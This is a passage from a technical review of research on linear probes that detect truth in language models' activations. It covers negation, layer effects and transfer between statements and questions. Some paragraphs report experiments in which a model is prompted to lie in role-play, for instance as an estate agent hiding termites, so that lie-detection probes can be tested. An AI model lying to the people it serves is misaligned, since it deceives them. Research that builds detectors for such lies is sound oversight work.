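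Adding the affirmative facts and the negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 52.6% and 60.1%. Levinstein and Herrmann took this as a sign that the probes were still not finding truth. Another possible explanation is that the training data contained too few negations, since the 550 negated company statements were mixed with about 16,000 affirmative statements and made up roughly 3% of the total. In the worked example, negating 3% of the training statements would turn the mass-mean direction only from (2, 4) to about (2, 3.7), and the reversal would persist until negations reached 37.5%. The calculation doesn't carry over exactly to their more flexible probes, but it shows that a small share of negations may not be enough to correct the direction a probe finds.

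Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The losses were low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Although they had normalized the affirmative and negated statements separately, the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". At the last layer, it gave the affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04. These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can still tell the two groups apart by differences other than their averages, such as the shape of their distributions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the linear version of CCS.

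Marks and Tegmark had better results with linear probes. Training on both affirmative and negated city statements improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes classified negated statements about Spanish vocabulary more accurately. It also produced directions that influenced the model's verdicts more. In LLaMA-2-13B, the effects of shifting activations along the mass-mean direction rose from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97.

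The benefit was less consistent for statements comparing numbers. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary but cut the mass-mean direction's effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. This surprised Marks and Tegmark, who did not explain it. More varied training data can evidently improve a probe's accuracy without bringing its direction closer to one the model uses.

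### Separating truth from polarity

These experiments left open whether a model has one truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, addressed this with statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version. They approximated the activation of each statement as

topic average + *t* · (general direction) + *t* · *s* · (polarity-dependent direction).

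This has the same form as the worked example, with the general direction in place of the truth coordinate and the polarity-dependent direction in place of the fact coordinate. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to find the two directions that minimized the squared error of the approximation, then tested them on a topic they had left out. The general direction separated true from false statements of both polarities, with AUROC close to 1. The polarity-dependent direction had AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements found a mixture of the two directions.

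To check whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues removed differences between topics, then averaged the true and the false activations of each dataset separately. Two directions accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variation, and they nearly coincided with the two found earlier. Adding statements joined with "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not reveal a third direction of similar importance. The 60% covers only differences between true and false statements, and the same two directions account for about 10% of the variation in the original activations.

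Their remedy is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. They also propose a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It first finds the general truth direction, then a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, and finally fits a logistic regression to an activation's position along these two directions. TTPD includes the polarity direction because the two kinds of statement need slightly different cut-offs. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of TTPD and other probes trained on both polarities.

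| Probe | Statements on unseen topics | Lies and truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| Mass-mean with a fitted cut-off | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS on statements and their negations | 84.8 | 73 |

For the lies, Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. They sorted its replies by hand and tested the probes on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Mass-mean comes within a few points of TTPD in both columns, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from balancing the data rather than from TTPD's extra steps. Logistic regression was trained on the same balanced data but did much worse on the replies, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. Here the problem was its direction as well as its cut-off, since the direction separated the replies with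 an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with about 1.00 for the general direction.

A probe trained on data with balanced polarity can still rely on other features that correlate with truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The probe failed on other topics, so each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth. Bürger and colleagues therefore also include equal numbers of statements from each topic.

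In an online response to the paper, Kretschmar asks whether the general direction is a basic feature of the model. It might combine truth with something else that never varied in the training data, such as the language of the statement. In the worked example, the fact coordinate looks like truth when every statement is affirmative because polarity doesn't vary. TTPD trained only on English was just a few percentage points less accurate on the German statements, which partly answers the objection. But researchers can only test for properties they have thought of.

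The lies raise the same problem. The model mostly lied when its instructions gave it an incentive and told the truth when they didn't, so a probe could have detected the incentive. Bürger and colleagues found that TTPD correctly classified 82% of truthful replies given despite an incentive to lie, but there were only six such replies.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger dataset of 8,916 responses, in which three models played characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character and a probe therefore couldn't use differences between the instructions. The researchers, who include Bürger, call for training data that separate truth from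 the concepts that usually accompany it.

### How the result depends on the layer and the model

Bürger and colleagues used the layer at which true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. Poulis and colleagues instead trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated unseen affirmative statements almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROC near 0, while those from the middle layers did well. A probe can therefore separate affirmative statements almost perfectly and still rank negated ones backwards.

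Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of Bürger's directions. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for the larger share, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was falling.

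The worked example predicts much the same pattern. Its variation along the truth and fact coordinates is proportional to a² and b² respectively, and the chosen values give a ratio of 1 to 4, close to the ratio at layer 7. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a score of 2(a² − b²). It should therefore rank negated statements backwards when b is larger than a, do no better than guessing when a and b are equal, and rank them correctly when a is larger. The match can only be approximate, because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression and a model's two directions need not be perpendicular.

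The same arithmetic explains a pattern Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, affirmative and negated statements separated along opposite directions. The directions then became perpendicular and, in later layers, aligned. In the example, a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along (a, b), and one trained on negated statements points along (a, −b). Their cosine similarity is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which rises from −1 through 0 toward 1 as the truth coordinate a grows relative to b.

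Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. The probes must also capture something else, because all the training statements had the same polarity, so polarity alone couldn't have separated the true ones from the false ones. Association explains both the near-perfect scores and the reversal. Poulis and colleagues also conclude that Bürger's two directions reflect a transitional stage of the model's computation rather than a universal property of truth. Bürger and colleagues found two directions in several other models, but they chose the layer in the same way each time and may have chosen a similar stage. Their advice to balance the data applies either way, because balancing cancels the fact coordinate whatever its size.

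The type of statement also affects the layers at which a probe can detect truth. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for city statements became accurate at much earlier layers than probes for simple arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52.", or for statements about how many cities on a list of five are in a given country. At a layer that works well for simple facts, the model may not yet have calculated whether an arithmetic statement is true. A probe trained there can use only partial results or whatever else separates the true examples from the false ones.

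Bao and colleagues attribute failures on negation to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of Bürger's six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat guessing on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Larger and more capable models seemed to represent truth more consistently, but Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. One would expect mixed results across topics at that layer, and a later layer might have given better ones.

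The choice of layer can't explain every reversal, though. Levinstein and Herrmann saw reversals in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, well past the point at which probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recover. Their model was older, and their probes were nonlinear and read the last word rather than the full stop. Any of these differences could be responsible, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

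### Whether "No" works like "not"

The worked example uses the same symbol for the polarity of a statement and the answer to a question. This assumes that a model handles "No" as it handles "not", but almost all the evidence above concerns "not".

There is reason to expect a probe to find different directions in the two tasks. In "The city of Paris is not in France.", the word "not" comes before the country, and the probe reads the full stop at the end. The model can therefore compare the fact with the polarity at several tokens before the one the probe reads. In a question with an answer attached, "No" is often the final token, so the model has to make the whole comparison at the token the probe reads. Other differences between the texts may also matter. For instance, Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model whether a statement is correct changes the probe's direction.

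Even among statements, the effect of opposite wordings can differ between models. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but along a common direction in LLaMA-2-70B. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues found that both kinds separated along the general direction but not along the polarity-dependent one. A reversal between two wordings in one model is therefore weak evidence about other wordings or other models.

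A direct test would be to train a probe on affirmative statements and score it separately on answers ending in "Yes" and answers ending in "No", at every layer. If "No" works like "not", the probe should do well on "Yes" answers at every layer but rank false "No" answers above true ones in early layers. Scoring the two groups together would hide this difference. In the worked example, the affirmative probe has an AUROC of 1 on "Yes" answers and 0 on "No" answers, but 0.75 on all of them together. Its accuracy with a cut-off of zero is 50%, because it classifies both answers about France as true and both about Australia as false. But it scores the right answer above the wrong one for each question (10 against 6 for France, and −6 against −10 for Australia), so it would be 100% accurate if it were judged by comparing the two answers, as CCS is.

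## The case for one representation of truth shared by both tasks

"The city of Paris is in France." and "Is the city of Paris in France? Yes" make the same claim. If a model represents whether the claim is true, the representation should depend on the text's meaning, not its form. Bao and colleagues adopt this hypothesis and test its prediction that a probe trained only on statements should also recognize right answers to questions.

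Even if both tasks share one representation of truth, some probes may fail to find it. The tests on negation showed that a probe can learn association from its training data even when the model also represents truth. But if a shared representation exists, probes should find it more reliably as their training data become more varied, and they should transfer better in models that represent truth more clearly. The earliest evidence on both predictions comes from statements alone.

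### Transfer between different kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark asked whether models have a single representation of truth that covers different subjects and sentence structures. Besides their simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, they wrote 1,500 statements that join two city statements with "and", and 1,500 that join two with "or". Each part of an "and" statement was true with a probability of 1/√2 (about 71%), independently of the other part, so half of the "and" statements were true.

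They also took three less tidy datasets from earlier research: 1,200 statements about companies, 4,450 general claims written by a language model and labeled by people, and 31,960 statements about facts such as which language a person spoke. Some of the general claims are ambiguous, such as the claim that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable, which is labeled true.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two of the simple datasets and tested them on all the others. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish vocabulary statements correctly with every probing method. The number comparisons and the vocabulary statements share almost no words and no subject matter, so recognition of a topic or a familiar name cannot explain this accuracy.

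Transfer was better in the two larger models than in LLaMA-2-7B. In the small model, activations for number statements clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, including truth, while smaller ones may represent only associations. Storing more facts would not necessarily improve transfer, because a larger model could store them without marking them all as true along a common direction. One exception to the trend, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain, is that mass-mean probes in the 70B model did poorly when trained on affirmative and negated city statements, although they did well when trained on number comparisons.

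Probes could also transfer between these datasets by tracking how probable the text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of ordinary text and ended each with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell the two endings apart did well on affirmative Spanish vocabulary statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as negated vocabulary statements (−0.89). Probes trained on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, did much better on negated vocabulary, so they must have used something other than probability.

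These results support the view that many kinds of statement share a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark did not test questions, so extending this view to questions requires separate evidence.

### The role of the model's capability

Bao and colleagues argue that a consistent truth direction appears only in capable models. Their main evidence is that probes transferred better from affirmative to negated statements as models became more capable. Knowing more facts cannot explain the improvement, because the affirmative and negated statements draw on the same facts. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, also fits the pattern. Its results on negation were close to those of Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B, and its general benchmark scores lie between theirs.

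The choice of probe also mattered less in more capable models. Bao and colleagues compared logistic regression, mass-mean, a small neural network, and a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between true and false examples. In Llama-2-13B-Chat and more capable models, all four gave nearly the same results on negation. If the difficulty lay in finding the direction, the methods would probably differ more.

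The same probes could classify statements joined with "and" or "or" after training only on single statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did better on "and" than on "or" for three of the topics, and across models, their accuracy was higher in more capable ones. A joined statement requires the model to judge both halves and combine the results. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would have less information to use, although two matching pairs in one sentence might still produce a stronger signal than one.

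Bao and colleagues applied the random-weights control described earlier only to statements, so it does not show whether questions use the same distinction. The effect of capability is also hard to isolate, because the more capable models in this comparison were mostly larger or more recent, and the single layer probed in each model may not correspond to the same stage of processing. The researchers tested models only up to 70 billion parameters, so they present the idea that stronger models will converge on one concept of truth as an untested hypothesis.

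### From statements to questions

In the most direct test of the shared view, Bao and colleagues trained their four probes on affirmative and negated statements about all six topics, using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then applied the probes unchanged to four question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | Where the model finds the answer | What the text ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Its own memory | The letter of one of four options |
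| TriviaQA | Trivia | Its own memory | A short answer the model generated |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | A passage in the prompt | The letter of one of four options |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | A passage in the prompt | "Yes" or "No" |

The researchers sampled 50 questions from each MMLU subject and attached the right letter to one copy of each question and a wrong letter to another, which gave 5,700 texts. They did the same with 1,000 SciQ questions. For BoolQ, they reversed some of the answers so that right and wrong ones were equally common.

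In MMLU, the probe reads a letter such as "B", which is neither true nor false until the model has matched it to an option and evaluated that option as an answer to the question. The training statements contain nothing like this, so their wording gives a probe little help on MMLU.

BoolQ, one of Burns and colleagues' ten datasets, comes closest to the yes/no task. But it changes the source of knowledge as well as the form of the text, because Bao and colleagues wanted to test whether probes trained on recalled facts would also detect agreement with a passage. A probe that succeeds on BoolQ can therefore handle both changes, but either one could explain a failure.

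The researchers also varied what came before the question. MMLU prompts had no examples, five examples with right answers, or five examples with wrong answers in the last three. TriviaQA prompts had five or 20 examples with right answers. For BoolQ, the researchers tried prompts with and without a list of the two possible answers, and prompts with one example that had a right or wrong answer.

Bao and colleagues report that the probes transferred to all four datasets and to a summarization task that involved telling accurate summaries from invented ones. Examples in the prompt generally improved the probes' AUROC. On MMLU, using wrong answers in three of the five examples made almost no difference. They conclude that the probes classify the final answer, with the earlier ones serving as context.

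That conclusion fits the shared view, but the improvement suggests that a model's representation of a right answer may line up with its representation of a true statement only once the model has recognized the task. Wrong examples provide no reliable information about the facts, but they still show that the text consists of questions followed by letters. Listing the possible answers also helped in most of the Llama tests. In Mistral-7B, though, listing "Yes" and "No" made the probes less accurate on BoolQ, which Bao and colleagues attribute to a weaker model's difficulty interpreting the options.

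The BoolQ scores combine "Yes" and "No" answers, so they can hide a reversal on the "No" answers, as in the earlier worked example. The probes in this test were also trained on negated statements. That should prevent the reversal if a model handles "No" the way it handles "not", but the combined scores cannot show whether it does.

### How strong the transfer is

Bao and colleagues also use random guessing as the baseline for question answering, so a probe could perform quite weakly and still count as transferring to questions. Poulis and colleagues say that probes transfer less well to MMLU and TriviaQA than to logical variants of statements. They consider the reason unclear but mention three possibilities: the wide range of knowledge the questions test, ambiguity in the questions, and the complexity of the task.

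An experiment on selective answering gives a more concrete idea of the probes' usefulness. From the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated for TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues kept only those to which the SVM probe gave a probability of truth above 0.5. Of all the answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe kept 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of those it kept were correct. These three figures determine what happened to an average 100 answers:

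| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 51.4 | 28.8 |
| Rejected | 3.9 | 15.9 |

As a filter, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones. Four out of five of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its AUROC would be about 0.64 if calculated only from its decisions to keep or reject, with ties counted as half. Its full range of scores may rank the answers better than that.

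Some of this success may come from recognizing hard questions, as with other probes tested on a model's own answers. MMLU and SciQ are better tests in this respect because every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a probe can't use a question's difficulty to predict whether the answer is right.

For MMLU, Bao and colleagues also trained new probes on 70% of the texts and tested them on the rest. These probes generally had a lower AUROC than the probes transferred from statements, which is perhaps the most striking result in favor of a shared representation. If right answers to exam questions had a strong direction of their own, training on labeled examples of those answers should have revealed it.

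Another possible explanation is the quality of the training data. The statements mostly concern simple facts, so their labels usually agree with what the model has learned. MMLU includes many hard questions, and when the model hasn't learned the answer, nothing in its activations corresponds to the label. Training on 70% of the 5,700 texts gives the probe 3,990 examples, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each activation. With so few examples, a linear probe can generally fit any labels perfectly, including those that amount to noise. A probe trained on the statements could therefore do better on MMLU than one trained on MMLU's noisier labels.

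A similar result within question answering supports this explanation. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by averaging the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then answered MMLU's high-school biology questions by choosing the option that scored highest along this direction. In both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, this was about 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A direction computed from MMLU's own biology questions improved accuracy by about eight points in Gemma and not at all in Qwen. The researchers attribute ARC's advantage to its clearer questions and to the small number of MMLU examples available, 10 to 30 per subject. Because both datasets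 consist of questions, this advantage cannot come from any special property of statements.

The choice of layer may have hurt every probe's performance on MMLU. Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 because it separated true and false statements best. On ARC questions, Armstrong and colleagues got their best results at roughly layer 21 (about 65% of the model's depth) in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They tested no layer in the first half of the model, so their results don't show how layer 12 would have compared. But a later layer would make sense, since the model has to process four options and match the letter to one of them. Poulis and colleagues found a similar delay for counting and arithmetic. If the model has not computed whether an answer is correct by layer 12, a probe will do badly there even if statements and questions share a direction in later layers.

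This would explain the weak transfer even if both tasks share one representation of truth. It would also weaken the comparison with probes trained on MMLU, because those probes would have been trained at a layer where the model had barely begun to compute the shared direction. Repeating both tests at every layer could show whether this explanation is correct.

### Training on many tasks at once

If a probe fails to transfer because it has learned the peculiarities of one dataset, training it on many datasets should help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this to find out whether a single hyperplane can separate correct from incorrect text in every task. A hyperplane is the flat boundary between the activations that a linear probe classifies as true and those it classifies as false.

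They assembled 49 datasets and grouped them into 17 tasks. They used 14 tasks, with 41 datasets, for training and kept the other three for testing: giving short answers without a passage, summarizing news articles, and choosing the right continuation of a text. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for LLaMA2-7b-chat. The top row is for probes tested on new questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset that measures whether models repeat human falsehoods. The other rows are for probes tested on the eight datasets from the three test tasks.

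| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight test datasets | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from the training tasks | Eight test datasets | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| All 49 datasets | Eight test datasets | 79.1 | 71.6 |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was nearly useless on other tasks. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on tasks the probe hadn't seen by 15 to 20 points, to about five points above what the researchers got by asking the model whether each answer was correct. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks. The number of examples per dataset mattered far less, since ten worked about as well as 800.

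This is what we would expect if both tasks share one representation of truth. A feature that accompanies truth in one dataset may accompany falsehood in another or be absent, so mixing datasets reduces its influence, much as mixing affirmative and negated statements cancels such associations. What remains is the feature that accompanies truth in every dataset. The mass-mean probe also did better on the unfamiliar tasks in the stronger model, reaching 77.1% in Mistral-7B compared with 73.9% in LLaMA2-13b-chat.

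Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned all of LLaMA2-7b-chat to judge correctness, then applied the probes they had fitted before the fine-tuning. The probes' accuracy rose to 75.2% for logistic regression and 74.5% for mass-mean. The fine-tuning apparently strengthened a distinction the model already made, along roughly the same direction.

One weakness in the evidence is that GPT-4 wrote the incorrect answers or summaries for four of the eight test datasets and some of the training datasets, so a probe might learn to recognize GPT-4's style. This seems to have mattered when the test datasets were included in training. More than half of the resulting improvement in logistic regression's accuracy came from the two summarization datasets, and on one of them, XSum, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 90.2%. Style is less likely to explain the transfer to unfamiliar tasks, where the mass-mean probe averaged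 71.5% on the four datasets that supply their own wrong answers and 69.4% on the four that use GPT-4's.

The training and test tasks also overlap a little. The training data include versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another collection of factual questions, in which GPT-4 expanded the short answers into full sentences. The test datasets include the short-answer versions of both. But the probes did no better on these two than on the other test datasets, so the overlap cannot have helped much.

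A more serious difficulty is that Liu and colleagues' probe could rely on one part of the model for factual questions and a different part for summaries. Its input was not an activation from a single layer but the outputs of several attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. LLaMA2-7b-chat has 1,024 of these heads. For each training dataset, the researchers picked the one or two heads that best separated correct from incorrect examples, then joined the outputs of all the chosen heads into one vector and trained a linear probe on it. They suggest themselves that information about truth may be in different places in the model for different datasets.

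The experiment therefore shows that one fixed set of weights works reasonably well across many tasks, which is useful to anyone building a detector. It doesn't show that the model has a single direction for truth. A probe that combined several narrower signals could also do well on a new task that resembled some of its training tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which also covers joint training on several domains, concludes that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist in the same model.

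For statements and yes/no questions in particular, the evidence from Liu and colleagues is indirect. Three of their training datasets consist of plain statements, and in several others the text ends in "yes" or "no", for example in answer to whether two sentences mean the same thing. The eight test datasets contain neither kind, so the averages do not measure how well a probe trained on one kind would work on the other.

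### Transfer from a single question-answering dataset

Some transfer is possible without combining datasets. The direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed from 50 science questions also worked on other subjects. The table shows how many percentage points it gained or lost compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

| Test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
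|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The gains on world history are the best evidence here for a general signal, because the subject has little in common with school science. On TruthfulQA, the science direction helped, but a direction computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions produced gains of 38 to 45 points. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the science direction hurt performance. The researchers conclude that models represent factual correctness, plausibility and the kind of truthfulness that TruthfulQA measures in largely independent directions.

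HellaSwag is weak evidence for that conclusion in two of the three models. In Gemma and Llama, even a direction computed from HellaSwag's own examples did worse than the model's probabilities, so there was no working HellaSwag direction to compare with the science direction. In Qwen, HellaSwag's own direction gained about six points, so the contrast with the science direction is stronger evidence.

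Two directions can have a low cosine similarity because one was estimated from too little data. This may have happened in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the cosine similarity between the science direction and the MMLU biology direction was below 0.16 in absolute value. The biology direction came from only a few dozen questions and did not improve accuracy on MMLU biology at all, while the science direction improved it by 20 points. The TruthfulQA results are harder to reconcile with a single direction, because TruthfulQA's own direction worked very well and the science direction produced only part of the gain.

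## The case for separate representations in each task

The contrast between TruthfulQA's own direction and the science direction suggests that a model may not encode truth in the same way for every kind of answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that truthfulness information in language models is "skill-specific". In their view, a model uses different internal mechanisms to recall who starred in a film, solve a sum or work out what a pronoun refers to, and each mechanism corresponds to its own notion of truth. A probe trained on one of these tasks learns that task's signal, so it should work on other tasks that need the same skill and fail on the rest.

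This view, unlike the shared view, also predicts that training on a mixture of tasks will help only when the mixture includes the skill that the new task needs.

### Detecting a model's own errors

Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. The models answered in their own words, and the researchers labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. They then trained logistic regression probes to tell right answers from wrong ones.

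The probes worked best on the part of the reply that gives the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe for the instruction-tuned Mistral had an AUROC of 0.85 on the last token of the answer, compared with 0.71 on the last token of the whole reply.

The table shows AUROC for this model on eight of the datasets. The "outputs" column is for a method that scores each answer by its lowest logit, without using activations. A logit is the number a model computes for a possible next token before converting the numbers to probabilities.

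| Dataset | What the model has to do | Outputs | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall facts | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | Recall and combine facts | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Movies | Recall who played a role | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Winobias | Resolve a pronoun despite gender stereotypes | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande | Resolve a pronoun using common sense | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
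| NLI | Judge whether one text implies another | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Math | Solve word problems | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | Classify film reviews | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Orgad and colleagues then tested probes trained on each dataset on all the others. Their score was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards could still count as a success. Most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely beat the output-based method, which doesn't use activations, so these scores give little support for a shared representation. Orgad and colleagues conclude that earlier evidence of transfer may have been overstated.

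The main exceptions were tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI. The grouping isn't perfect, since probes transferred better in one direction than the other between TriviaQA and the math problems, and the researchers could not explain why.

Subtracting the output-based score means that a transferred probe needs an AUROC above 0.87 to beat the outputs on IMDB, while on Winogrande almost any signal is enough. A tie doesn't show that the probe and the outputs carry the same information, though both scores could reflect the same underlying representation if the model tends to give high logits to answers it represents as true. Combining the scores would be more informative, because a combination that beat the outputs alone would show that the transferred probe had added information.

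### Comparing the probes' weights

Poor transfer could also come from probes that fit quirks of their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the probes' weights as well as their scores. The experiments used three models and seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ), SimpleQA, SQuAD (questions about a passage), BioASQ (biology questions), and two sets of math problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. The models generated the answers, as in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, and another language model labeled them right or wrong. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

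Probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's datasets, but AUROC fell sharply in most other transfers. The biology and math probes were the most isolated. The researchers call the first three datasets factual recall, although they also describe TriviaQA as reading comprehension with a passage. This illustrates a weakness in the skill-specific view. Unless researchers define the skills in advance, they can explain any pattern of transfer by saying that tasks share a skill whenever probes transfer between them.

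The cosine similarity between probe directions was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ but below 0.5 for most pairs. Azizian and colleagues describe these pairs as nearly orthogonal, although a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Low similarity can also have causes other than separate representations. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a transferred probe lost.

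Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. Their training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values,

λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ₃₅₈₄|),

which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The numbers whose weights remain are the probe's support. Sparse probes were about as accurate as ordinary ones on their own tasks, but most pairs had less than 15% of their supports in common. For TriviaQA and NQ, the overlap was more than 30%.

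Sparse training can produce nearly disjoint supports even when the signal is the same in both tasks, so such supports don't prove that each task uses different parts of the activation. Suppose two numbers in the activation both equal +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same scores and the same penalty, so which of them training finds depends on small accidents in the data. One dataset could lead to (1, 0) and another to (0, 1), and these supports would not overlap at all, although either probe would work perfectly on both datasets. The overlap between sparse probes trained on different samples of one dataset would be a useful benchmark for the 15% overlap.

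In a plot of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was much less prominent than the difference between tasks. This evidence is also inconclusive, because two clusters can be far apart even if right and wrong answers are separated along parallel directions in both.

### Training on mixtures of tasks

Azizian and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from training probes on several tasks at once. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset.

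They then asked whether the right direction for the seventh task was some combination of the other six. If θ₁ to θ₆ are the directions of the six other probes, any combination has the form

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆.

The researchers used labels from the seventh task to choose the best values of α₁ to α₆, but the combined probe still did worse than an unrestricted probe trained on the same task. At least part of the best direction for the new task was therefore missing from the other probes.

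The researchers also tried a more flexible "mixture of probes", in which they trained 16 small neural networks together with a component that chose which of them to use for each activation. On an unfamiliar task, it only matched a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when the researchers tuned its settings on that task.

When Azizian and colleagues included all seven datasets in training, however, one linear probe came close to the seven separate ones. Adding the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. They see this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another when added. But overlapping directions would interfere only if they conflicted. If all seven probes had the same direction, their sum would have that direction too and would also work. The result rules out serious conflict between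 the directions, but it is compatible with either separate or shared ones.

Another of their experiments shows that some signal did carry over to new tasks. They trained probes on all tasks but one and used them to decide which answers to accept on the remaining task, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones on average. A standard method of adjusting the cut-off changed these figures to 56% and 25%. AUROC calculated only from these decisions would average about 0.59 with the default cut-off and 0.66 with the adjusted one, which is better than guessing but well short of a reliable detector. A more cautious adjustment cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but also rejected three quarters of the right ones.

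Liu and colleagues, whose probes reached about 70% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks after training on 41 datasets, emphasized the improvement over a probe trained on one dataset, while Azizian and colleagues emphasized the shortfall from a probe trained on the target task. Their results look less at odds given this difference, because both groups' probes did better than guessing but worse than probes trained on the target task. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression gained another ten points when they added the test datasets to its training data.

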